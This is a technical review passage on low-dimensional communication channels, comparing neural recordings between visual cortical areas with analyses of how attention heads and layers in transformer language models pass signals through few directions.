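Just after a grating appeared, V1 activity correlated best with V2 activity about 3 milliseconds later, which fits a signal travelling forward along a direct connection. After the grating disappeared, V1 activity correlated best with V2 activity about 15 milliseconds earlier. The early forward peak was missing when the two groups of neurons responded to different parts of the visual field, as expected, since forward connections link neurons that respond to nearly the same place. A second set of recordings, from V1 and a later area, V4, in two awake monkeys, showed a similar shift while the stimulus was still on the screen.

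The patterns changed along with the timing. A score of 1 means that directions found in one period capture the correlation in a second period as well as the second period's own directions do. Directions from just after the grating appeared scored 0.59 late in the presentation and 0.36 after it ended. Directions from late in the presentation scored 0.94 in the middle of it, so noise in the estimates alone doesn't explain the low scores. Semedo and colleagues conclude that forward and backward signals may use separate channels, which would let feedback reach V1 without directly disturbing the signals V1 sends on.

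That is plausible, but "feedback-dominated" is a strong phrase for the balance they measured. Their index is the forward side of the correlation minus the backward side, divided by the sum of the two. After the grating disappeared, the index averaged −0.04 for V1 and V2, so the backward side made up 52% of the total. Both kinds of signal were probably present in every period. A cleaner test would separate them within a single period instead of comparing periods in which one or the other is slightly stronger.

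If V2 responds to V1 through a fixed linear map $W$, the covariance between the two areas is $\Sigma_X W$, where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance of V1's own activity. A change in V1's activity can therefore change which V1 patterns correlate with V2, even when no connection has changed. The researchers checked that their method reported no change when they held the covariance between areas fixed. This rules out one kind of artefact, but it doesn't explain why that covariance changed in the monkeys.

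### When the sender drives the receiver and the regression misses it

Recordings can't show how often a linear method misses real communication between brain areas, because nobody knows what was really communicated, but simulations have known connections. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* describes simulations in which one network of spiking neurons projects to another and receives no input back from it. Gozel and Doiron sampled 50 neurons from each network and applied reduced-rank regression, as one would with recordings.

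Gozel and Doiron then changed the receiver's internal connections without changing the link from the sender. In one version, inhibition spread over a wider area, and in the other it lasted longer. Both changes produced waves or patches of activity in the receiver, made the sender's activity a worse predictor of the receiver's, and lowered the estimated number of dimensions in the channel. When they made the same changes in the sender instead, prediction improved and the number of dimensions rose. An experimenter who saw only the regression results might have concluded that the connection between the areas had weakened in the first case and strengthened in the second.

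The two changes to the receiver, wide inhibition and slow inhibition, disrupted prediction for different reasons. To test whether the receiver's response was linear, Gozel and Doiron drove one half of a network at 7 spikes per second and the other at 3, then swapped the rates and added the two responses. In a linear network, this sum would equal the response to a uniform input of 10 spikes per second. The average neuron's rate differed from this sum by 5.3 spikes per second with wide inhibition, but by only 1.1 with slow inhibition.

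They next gave the receiver the same input spikes twice, changing only its neurons' starting voltages. With wide inhibition, individual spikes differed between runs, but the large-scale pattern of activity stayed the same. The sender was controlling the receiver's overall behaviour, but in a nonlinear way that the regression largely missed. With slow inhibition, even the large-scale pattern differed. The receiver was generating its own activity, which acted as noise that a better regression on the sender's activity could not have predicted.

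So a linear prediction can be poor even when the sender has strong control. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real cortex. Gozel and Doiron note that early sensory areas are thought to often operate in a nearly linear regime. If so, the V1–V2 results would be more reliable than results from areas involved in decisions.

The regression would miss less if it included the conditions that alter a link. Celotto and colleagues model the activity of a target population using a source population and a third variable, the modulator, which might be running speed, pupil size or the activity of another group of neurons. The modulator can multiply the source's effect as well as add to the target's activity. Attention is an obvious candidate. If it changes the gain of some directions between MT and SC, a map fitted in one attention condition will do worse in the other, as Srinath and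 colleagues found. A multiplicative model could test whether a single set of directions with changing gains explains both conditions.

Simulations and theory also suggest why the measured dimension might be low. The simplest explanation is the wiring. If the weights onto all the receiving neurons are combinations of a few basic patterns, the map has low rank. But Gozel and Doiron point out that networks with high-rank connections can also produce low-dimensional shared fluctuations when something upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition.

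*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats the channel as a product of the whole circuit's dynamics. For small amounts of noise, the theory calculates the covariance $C$ of the neurons' fluctuations from

$$JC + CJ^{\top} = -LDL^{\top}.$$

Here $J$ describes how a small change in each neuron's activity affects how fast the others' activity changes, and the right-hand side describes the noise entering the circuit. The theory then divides the neurons into a source and a target and finds the best low-rank prediction of the target's activity from the source's.

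How quickly an activity pattern fades affects its variance. For a single pattern that fades at rate $a$ and receives noise of strength $D$, the equation reduces to $-2aC = -D$, so the variance $C$ is $D/2a$. With the same noise, a pattern that fades ten times more slowly has ten times the variance. If two areas share a few slow patterns, those patterns could dominate the regression even though the wiring passes on many others.

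That can't be the full explanation for V1 and V2. These slow patterns should also dominate activity within V1, but Semedo and colleagues found that V1's dominant patterns were not the ones that best predicted V2 activity. The theory's prediction about coherence between the areas implies that which patterns stand out may depend on frequency. Until someone tests that prediction, low-rank wiring and circuit dynamics both remain reasonable explanations. Low-rank wiring would block the other directions under all conditions, while slow dynamics might still let a strong enough push along them reach V2.

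### Silencing one area, and how few neurons anyone has recorded

The V1–V2, V1–V4 and MT–SC findings are correlational. The recordings behind the null-space account of movement are also correlational, although the known projections to the spinal cord make a causal reading more credible. Gozel and Doiron's results are causal, but they come from a simulation.

The most direct causal evidence from brains comes from mice. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area called LM by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons, and recorded from the other area. Because they chose the timing, a consistent change in the other area must have resulted from the silencing, which correlations between recordings could not establish.

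The two areas influenced each other, and the influence changed during the response to a single stimulus. The preprint of *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* reports that silencing one area affected different groups of neurons in the other at different moments, in both the forward and the backward direction. The effect also depended on context. Averaging over the whole response to measure the channel would have blurred these differences.

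But the effect of silencing can change even if the connections don't, because silencing removes the sender's current contribution, which depends on its state. In the three-unit example, silencing the sender in the state (3, 1, 2) takes away an input of (4, 2). If the sender has moved to (1, 0, 6), silencing takes away (1, 6). The receiver's second input now loses more than its first, though the map from sender to receiver is the same. Silencing also removes all of an area's activity at once, so it can't show which directions in the sender mattered. To find that out, an experimenter would have to push the sender along chosen directions, some inside the estimated channel and some outside, and compare the effects on the receiver.

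The samples are also very small. In each of five V1–V2 sessions, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2. In their V1–V4 sessions, they recorded 34 to 128 neurons in V1 and 12 to 84 in V4. Srinath and colleagues recorded 26 MT units and 21 SC units in one session, and prediction kept improving as they included more of the MT units. These are a tiny fraction of the neurons in each area, and the animals were looking at simple patterns. A linear map onto 24 V2 neurons can't have a rank above 24, however many dimensions of V1 activity affect the rest of V2.

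<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not draw on S3 (Semedo's 2018 dissertation), because the researcher's question about whether the "not to be used" restriction covers it is still open. If it is cleared, its neuron counts and dimension estimates belong in the V1–V2 part. The hippocampal–prefrontal (2025) and labelled-projection (2026) studies are missing because no page covered them, and the "hundred milliseconds" figure is left out as unconfirmed. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) was not among the pages either: that account rests on Lebedev's commentary and general knowledge, and needs checking against the paper. -->

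## How attention heads pass signals through a few directions

A narrow channel between two attention heads is notable only if it is narrower than the heads' design requires. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each of the 144 heads works internally with only 64, so each of a head's maps can pass on at most 64 independent directions.

Even with this limit, the heads' subspaces can overlap. If two heads' subspaces had random orientations, about a twelfth (64/768) of the variance the first head writes would fall in the subspace the second reads. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ran into this overlap when tracing circuits in GPT-2 small, where most earlier heads write at least something into the subspaces that a given later head reads.

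### Three ways into a later head

The query and key maps, which set where a head attends, combine into one matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Up to a scaling factor, the head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors at those positions. The value and output maps, which control the copying, combine into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^{\top}$. This matrix turns the stream vector at an attended position into what the head adds at the current position.

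Suppose an earlier head added $w_i$ at position $i$ and $w_j$ at position $j$, and call the rest of the stream at those positions $r_i$ and $r_j$. The later head's score then splits exactly into four terms:

$$r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_j \;+\; w_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j \;+\; w_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_j.$$

The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. In the third, it enters through the queries (Q-composition). The fourth term depends on both routes, and Wang proves that it vanishes if either is blocked. The later head can also copy the earlier head's output. This is V-composition, and it depends on the product of the two heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices.

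The standard example of K-composition involves induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace" and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the next position. The position of "Lovelace" therefore holds information about "Ada", which enters the induction head's keys and matches the query from the second "Ada".

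### Scoring a connection from the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well one component's output lines up with another's input. If the writer writes through a matrix $W$ and the reader reads through a matrix $R$, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, for example, $W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ and $R$ is the transpose of the later head's $W_{QK}$. Computing the score takes only the weights.

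Wang, who extends the score to MLP neurons and to the model's input and output matrices, shows that its square is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these directions. The score is 0 if the reader receives nothing the writer writes, and 1 only if each uses a single direction and those directions coincide.

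In $d$ dimensions, a randomly oriented unit vector has on average $1/d$ of its squared length along any given direction. If one head's subspace were rotated at random, every $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ would therefore average $1/d$. Because $C^2$ is a weighted average of these terms, it would also average $1/d$, however each head distributed its weight. In GPT-2 small, this chance level for $C^2$ is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

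### A one-dimensional channel for avoiding a name

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave the first detailed account of a narrow channel between heads. They started with heads in GPT-2 small that other researchers had shown to interact. These heads help the model complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John bought a drink for". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

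A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first, and its output enters the values of later inhibition heads. The inhibition heads' output enters the queries of a mover head and reduces its attention to "John". The mover head copies whichever name it attends to most, so the model predicts "Mary". The mover head that Merullo and colleagues studied is 9.9, meaning layer 9, head 9.

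They first computed composition scores for whole heads, but pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. When they scored the components separately, the known links stood out. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. In the duplicate-token head, two components stood out, which suggests a two-dimensional channel.

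A high score doesn't show that the model uses the channel, so the researchers edited the weights. Their measure, the inhibition score, is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the top-scoring component from one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. The effects were modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 components in one of four inhibition heads. When the researchers instead kept only the top-scoring component in each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. A few directions therefore carried close to half of the inhibition, and the rest depended on other components.

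Keeping only the component with the highest gain in each head left a score of just 0.04. The directions these heads write most strongly were not the ones that mattered for the mover head. Similarly, Semedo and colleagues found that the dominant activity patterns in area V1 of the visual cortex were not the best predictors of activity in V2.

Merullo and colleagues also worked out what the channel carries. They replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a vector along its top-scoring component's output direction, and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, the mover head attended less to the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it attended less to the second, whichever name was correct. The signal therefore points to a position in the text, not to a particular name.

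Editing a subspace can have effects that the model would not produce on its own, so they also swapped the naturally occurring values in the inhibition channel between similar sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the right name but changed its answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work changed no answers, and a direction optimized for the task changed 45.1%. The channel is clearly important for choosing the name, but it doesn't determine the choice by itself.

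The same method found no narrow channel for K-composition. No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. A likely reason is that a previous-token head has to convey more information than an inhibition head. An inhibition head only has to distinguish the first name from the second, so one number is enough. A previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, so one or two directions would probably not be enough.

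### When a narrow channel gets crowded

Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with prompts that list several objects to buy, then repeat all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. It gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to pick the last object whether or not that is correct.

The researchers set three inhibition components to many combinations of values and recorded which object the mover head attended to. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. When the researchers set the components to a point in the region for the correct object, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four objects.

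The experimenters had to know where the answer was, so this isn't a practical fix. But it shows that the mover head can often find the right object if the channel holds the right value, so part of the failure comes from what earlier layers write there. The shrinking regions and the smaller benefit for long lists are consistent with crowding. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the unedited model's error comes from crowding and how much comes from channel values that point to the wrong place even when there is enough room. Larger models also do worse on longer lists, though their accuracy falls more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether these models use the same mechanism.

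### Why whole-head scores can hide a channel

A whole-head score can miss a one-dimensional link. Suppose a writer and a reader each spread their weight equally over 64 directions in GPT-2 small. One of the writer's directions is the same as one of the reader's, and the other 63 on each side have random orientations. The shared direction contributes $(1/64)^2$, or about 0.00024, to $C^2$, and the rest contribute about 0.00126. The total of 0.0015 is only 16% above chance. If we score the writer's matching component alone, $C^2$ is 1/64, or twelve times chance, while the other components stay close to chance.

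A 16% excess is still statistically detectable because whole-head scores barely vary under random rotation. Using Wang's formula for that variation, the example is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But a large share of real pairs are at least that far from chance.

Wang calculated the scores for every pair of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. In untrained models, only 2–3% were that far from chance on either side. In GPT-2 small, the scores looked like this:

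| Kind of composition | Pairs above chance | Median, in standard deviations | Pairs below chance | Median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | +16 | 34% | −8 |
| Queries | 61% | +18 | 27% | −7 |
| Values | 25% | +15 | 65% | −10 |

Wang calls the pairs below chance avoidant, because the directions that one head writes and the other reads are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. The models develop this avoidance late in training. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key pairs were above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below, but by the end of training 27% were below. Wang leaves open why avoidance is most common for values. One possibility is that it keeps heads from accidentally copying each other's output.

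Most "avoidant" heads can probably still affect each other, so the term can suggest more separation than there is. One GPT-2 pair that Wang examined closely scored 15.7 standard deviations above chance. Perfectly perpendicular subspaces, which have a $C^2$ of zero, would have scored 36 below, so one standard deviation is a thirty-sixth of the chance level. The pair's $C^2$ was therefore only about 1.4 times chance. On the same scale, a pair 10 standard deviations below chance would still have more than 70% of the chance level.

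### Finding the heads that copy

Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs are significantly above chance, so Wang used a stricter test to choose which links to map. The test compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. It kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads with the strongest induction behaviour.

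Wang then froze the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their average values and measured how well the model could still copy. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so a model could predict only the second half, by copying the first. GPT-2 small's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, normally fell from 12.6 nats in the first half to 0.2 in the second. Each additional nat means the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability. Freezing the community removed 94.7% of the improvement between the halves. Freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%.

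Freezing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the improvement, and freezing only the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9%. These add up to well over 100%, so the two groups must partly back each other up. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the improvement, while freezing the whole 47-head community destroyed 93.4%, so an experimenter who froze only those five would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

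The evidence was weaker in some of the other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random heads matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the copying, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, freezing the community destroyed 97.1% of the copying, while freezing random sets of heads from outside it destroyed only 2.9%. But the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to call it a specialized circuit.

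Wang's results may differ from those of Merullo and colleagues, who found whole-head scores too noisy to use, partly because Wang judges each pair of heads against similar pairs. But the kind of link probably matters more. Wang's clearest success is with induction, where previous-token head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score of any head writing to each of the five induction heads. This includes its link to 5.5, in which Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding component. Both results make sense if the induction signal uses many directions, because a whole-head score adds them up even when none stands out. The inhibition signal has one strong direction among 64, so Wang's success with induction is not evidence that whole-head scores would have found the inhibition channel.

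### Deleting two dimensions of the stream

Wang also used the weights to look for directions that many heads share. For a given direction of the stream, Wang measured the fraction of each head's query, key, value and output weights that lies along it, then summed these fractions over all heads and the input and output matrices. Principal component analysis found the directions with the largest totals. From the top ten, Wang picked the two whose tie to a token's position in the text was strongest relative to their tie to its identity, on the theory that copying depends on tracking positions.

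Deleting these two directions before every layer and before the unembedding destroyed 82–96% of the copying in six models. For comparison, Wang deleted the two directions along which a middle layer's activations vary most on ordinary text ("activation PCA" in the table). Each cell gives the share of copying destroyed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Activation PCA | Two random directions |
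|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 nats | 87.4%, +7.0 nats | 0.2%, +0.1 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 nats | 88.5%, +7.7 nats | 1.3%, +0.1 nats |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 nats | 86.6%, +3.4 nats | 0.1%, +0.0 nats |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 nats | 42.0%, +3.8 nats | 3.0%, +0.2 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 nats | 78.0%, +7.2 nats | 0.2%, +0.0 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 nats | 84.5%, +8.2 nats | 0.2%, +0.0 nats |

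On copying alone, activation PCA comes within eight percentage points of Wang's method in five of the six models, and in two it destroys more of the copying. The case for Wang's directions therefore depends on whether deleting them does less damage elsewhere, which it does in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, deleting them raised the loss on the random first half of the test text from 12.6 to 12.8 nats, while deleting the activation PCA directions raised it to 18.4. Even so, a rise of 1.6 nats on ordinary text means the model gives the right token about a fifth of its former probability.

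In the Pythia models, deleting the two directions raises the loss by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing at random from about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the damaged models predict text about as badly as random guessing. They also can't copy, but that is expected of models this damaged. The experiment shows that these models depend on the two directions, but it can't show that the directions serve copying in particular.

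The Pythia result also relies on the model's activations, not just its weights. GPT-2 has a matrix of position codes that Wang could compare with each direction, but Pythia has no such matrix because it encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Wang therefore estimated the position signal by averaging the model's activations on random tokens. Using position to choose the directions mattered, since picking the top two shared directions in Pythia-160m without regard to position destroyed only 46% of the copying.

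Two directions that many heads share also differ from a two-dimensional link between one writer and one reader. The deletion is weak evidence of how many dimensions the layers use in total, because a model can depend on a few directions for one purpose and hundreds more for others.

### From possible channels to traffic on a prompt

A composition score describes which connections the weights make possible. Wang stresses that the map shows these potential connections, not which ones a model uses on a particular text. For example, a reading head may respond strongly to a direction along which the writing head writes nothing on a given prompt. The distinction between gain and variance in brain recordings is similar.

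After splitting the heads into components, Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 had the strongest link to mover head 9.9. Head 8.3 is not one of the inhibition heads, and no earlier study had connected it to the mover head. Removing the linked component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01 on the sentences about Mary and John. On other text, head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would make sensible continuations. After "I am reading the", for instance, it attends to "book" if the word has appeared earlier. Adding its signal to the stream raised the mover head's attention to such words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. The channel exists in the weights, but the name task hardly uses it, and its role elsewhere is still uncertain.

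Some of the links in Wang's map do carry signals. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of MLP neurons in which one neuron's output direction and a later neuron's input direction have a cosine of at least 0.5, compared with zero expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activities of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is only a correlation, and shared input could explain some of it.

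To trace the traffic on one prompt, Franco and Crovella break down the attention score itself. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ gives up to 64 pairs of directions, $u_k$ for queries and $v_k$ for keys, each with a gain $\sigma_k$. The score, again leaving aside a scaling factor, is then a sum of up to 64 terms:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_j).$$

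A term is large only if the gain is high and both positions have a strong signal along the matching directions. Many terms are small or negative and roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less and count the rest as signal. For instance, if the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2, the last five add up to −2, so only the first two count as signal. In GPT-2 small, this usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Which terms remained depended on the input, which a score computed from the weights can't capture.

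The rule for separating signal from noise is somewhat arbitrary, and letting positive and negative terms cancel keeps the count low. Later work replaced it with a causal criterion, in a method called attention-causal communication. The method looks for a small set of earlier outputs whose removal would stop a head from attending to a particular token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe an improved version called ACC++. It works in four steps:

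1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the stream vector into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one by one from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

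Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals traces a circuit back through the model. The circuits were much smaller than before because each candidate combines one component with one direction. On the name task, the average circuit shrank from 639 links to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a newer open model from Google. Most of the signals used a single direction. Removing sets of signals from the stream often changed task performance measurably, even though the stream vector hardly moved.

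This is the broadest evidence so far that heads often communicate through one direction at a time, but ACC++ is designed to find small sets of directions. It stops as soon as the attention weight falls below the threshold, so it may leave out other directions that support the connection. If five directions all strengthen a head's attention to a token and removing any two would bring it below the threshold, ACC++ returns only two. The single-direction result is therefore better evidence of how few directions must be removed to disrupt a head than of how many it uses.

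### The same heads with different signals

Tracing each prompt separately shows that a link can be narrow on any one prompt but wider across many. Franco and colleagues compared sentences in which the right name comes first with sentences in which it comes second. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. In Pythia-160m, the circuits grouped mainly by sentence wording. Head 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals it received in the two groups had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

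The researchers conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders. When the right name comes second, the signals reaching 9.9 mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the signals reflect more general features of the sentence's structure. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. They found that one inhibition component represents the two name positions as opposite ends of a single line. If 9.9 reads that line, reversing the names should flip the signal's sign without changing the channel. We would then expect a negative cosine even with one channel, so it isn't strong evidence for two.

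mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same heads for the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, because some signals between the shared heads were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare. A channel measured in English could therefore miss directions that the same two heads use in French. The estimates for V1 and V2 had the same limitation, since a channel fitted to one visual stimulus may not cover another.

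ACC++ also has a language model write a short description of each signal, based on text in which the signal is strong. A second check tests whether the description separates such text from random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. So even when a signal uses only one direction, people may not be able to work out what it means.

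### One channel spread over several heads

So far, the head has been the unit of analysis, but a model may spread one computation over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such cases in a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, without assigning any to a particular head. They trained the pieces so that, on any given input, a few could reproduce the model's output. The rest had to be removable in any combination, including those an adversarial search picked to cause the most damage.

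In one layer, a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent drive attention to the previous token. Each reads one direction of the residual stream. Their interaction is strongest when the two tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart. One head in the layer specializes in the previous token and gives it about 60% of its attention, but the interaction also affects several other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

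The subspaces that these heads' value maps read overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, and the subspaces they write overlap slightly more than random ones. The differences from chance are small, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as weak evidence. If the pattern is real, one pair of directions controls where several heads attend, while each head copies largely different information from that position. The control signal would then be very narrow, but the heads would together move many more dimensions of information than any one of them could. This pattern would also fit with the lack of a one-dimensional channel from the previous-token head in GPT-2 small.

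The query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks, and this interaction directs several heads to the boundaries between phrases. Removing the query subcomponent to block one behaviour would therefore probably disturb the other. Bushnaq and colleagues studied these interactions within a single layer and have not yet traced how attention subcomponents in one layer affect those in the next. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but can't trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

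## How many dimensions the layers use in total

Two attention heads can pass a signal through a single direction, but a layer contains dozens of heads and thousands of MLP neurons, all adding to the same residual stream. Whether whole layers communicate through a narrow subspace depends on how much the directions used by these components overlap.

### What each part of a layer writes

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, ran ordinary text through several open models. Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. From a middle layer, they collected 10 million activation vectors each for the attention output (the sum of what the layer's heads add to the stream), the MLP output, and the stream after the layer.

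After subtracting the mean, they computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of each collection, which are proportional to the standard deviations along its principal components. Their measure, effective rank, depends on how evenly these values are spread:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $n$ directions have equal shares, the effective rank is $n$. If one direction has everything, it is 1.

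Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, since 60% of 4,096 dimensions is about 2,500, nearly 20 times the 128 dimensions inside one head.

The heads overlap, so they don't fill the stream's 4,096 dimensions, although 32 heads with 128 dimensions each would be just enough to do so without overlap. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank to the matrix that projects the heads' combined results into the stream, because the matrix further shrinks the weakest directions.

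In every model listed, attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs. The stream's effective rank was less consistent. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, it was 990, below the attention output's 1,122. In the larger Qwen3-8B, it was 3,140 on Chinese text but only 2,000 on computer code, while the attention output stayed near 2,400 on both. A stream can have a lower effective rank than one of the outputs added to it if a few directions grow very large, because the shares then become uneven even though no direction has dropped to zero.

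Effective rank describes what a component writes, which may be more than the rest of the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each activation with its projection onto the top $n$ principal directions and measured how well the model still predicted text. They report the fraction of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero and $L_n$ is the loss with $n$ directions kept. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions to recover 99% of the loss, MLP outputs needed 95.3%, and the stream needed 96.9%. So about 1,600 dimensions of the attention output do nearly all of its work, but the stream needs almost 4,000.

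These are upper limits, because Wang and colleagues added directions in order of variance, and a different set of the same size might recover more. Each percentage also has its own baseline, which is how much the loss rises when that component is zeroed. Zeroing the stream in a middle layer removes everything the model has computed about the text so far, while zeroing one layer's attention output removes one contribution among many. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by 8 nats and zeroing the attention output raised it by 0.1, the missing 1% would be 0.08 nats for the stream and 0.001 for the attention output. The stream needs nearly all its top directions even though 99% recovery is probably a looser standard for it.

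### Six measures, six answers

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller numbers for the queries, keys and values in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Queries and keys had roughly 0.1% of the maximum possible rank, and values about 0.5%. The paper used the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction. Wang and colleagues studied different activations, but the choice of measure could produce a gap this large by itself.

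The four variances used earlier to illustrate the participation ratio were 9, 1, 1 and 1. Their standard deviations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the first direction has a share of one half and the others have one sixth each, which gives an effective rank of 3.5. The stable rank is 12/9, or 1.3. The measures differ more as the number of dimensions grows. The last column of this table describes a stream with 4,096 dimensions in which one direction has a standard deviation of 64 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1.

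| Measure | Variances 9, 1, 1, 1 | One strong direction among 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4,096 |
| Effective rank, from standard deviations | 3.5 | 3,901 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 3 | 3,277 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 2.3 | 128 |
| Participation ratio | 1.7 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.3 | 2 |

The activations in the last column use 95% of the space by the measure Wang and colleagues chose, but about 0.05% by stable rank.

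Several of these measures belong to one family. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, describe activations with an entropy that has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components if the mean has been removed. Raising the order gives the largest variances more weight. The exponential of $S_\alpha$ approaches the rank as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the variance-based effective rank as it approaches 1, and the stable rank as it grows without limit. At $\alpha = 2$ it equals the participation ratio. A low stable rank therefore means that one direction dominates. It says very little about whether the others are empty, and a faint signal in any of them would barely change it.

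Causal tests can give a different answer from all six measures. Suppose later layers respond only to one of the three weak directions in the four-variance example. Keeping that direction alone is then enough to recover their response, while keeping only the strongest direction, which has three quarters of the variance, recovers none of it.

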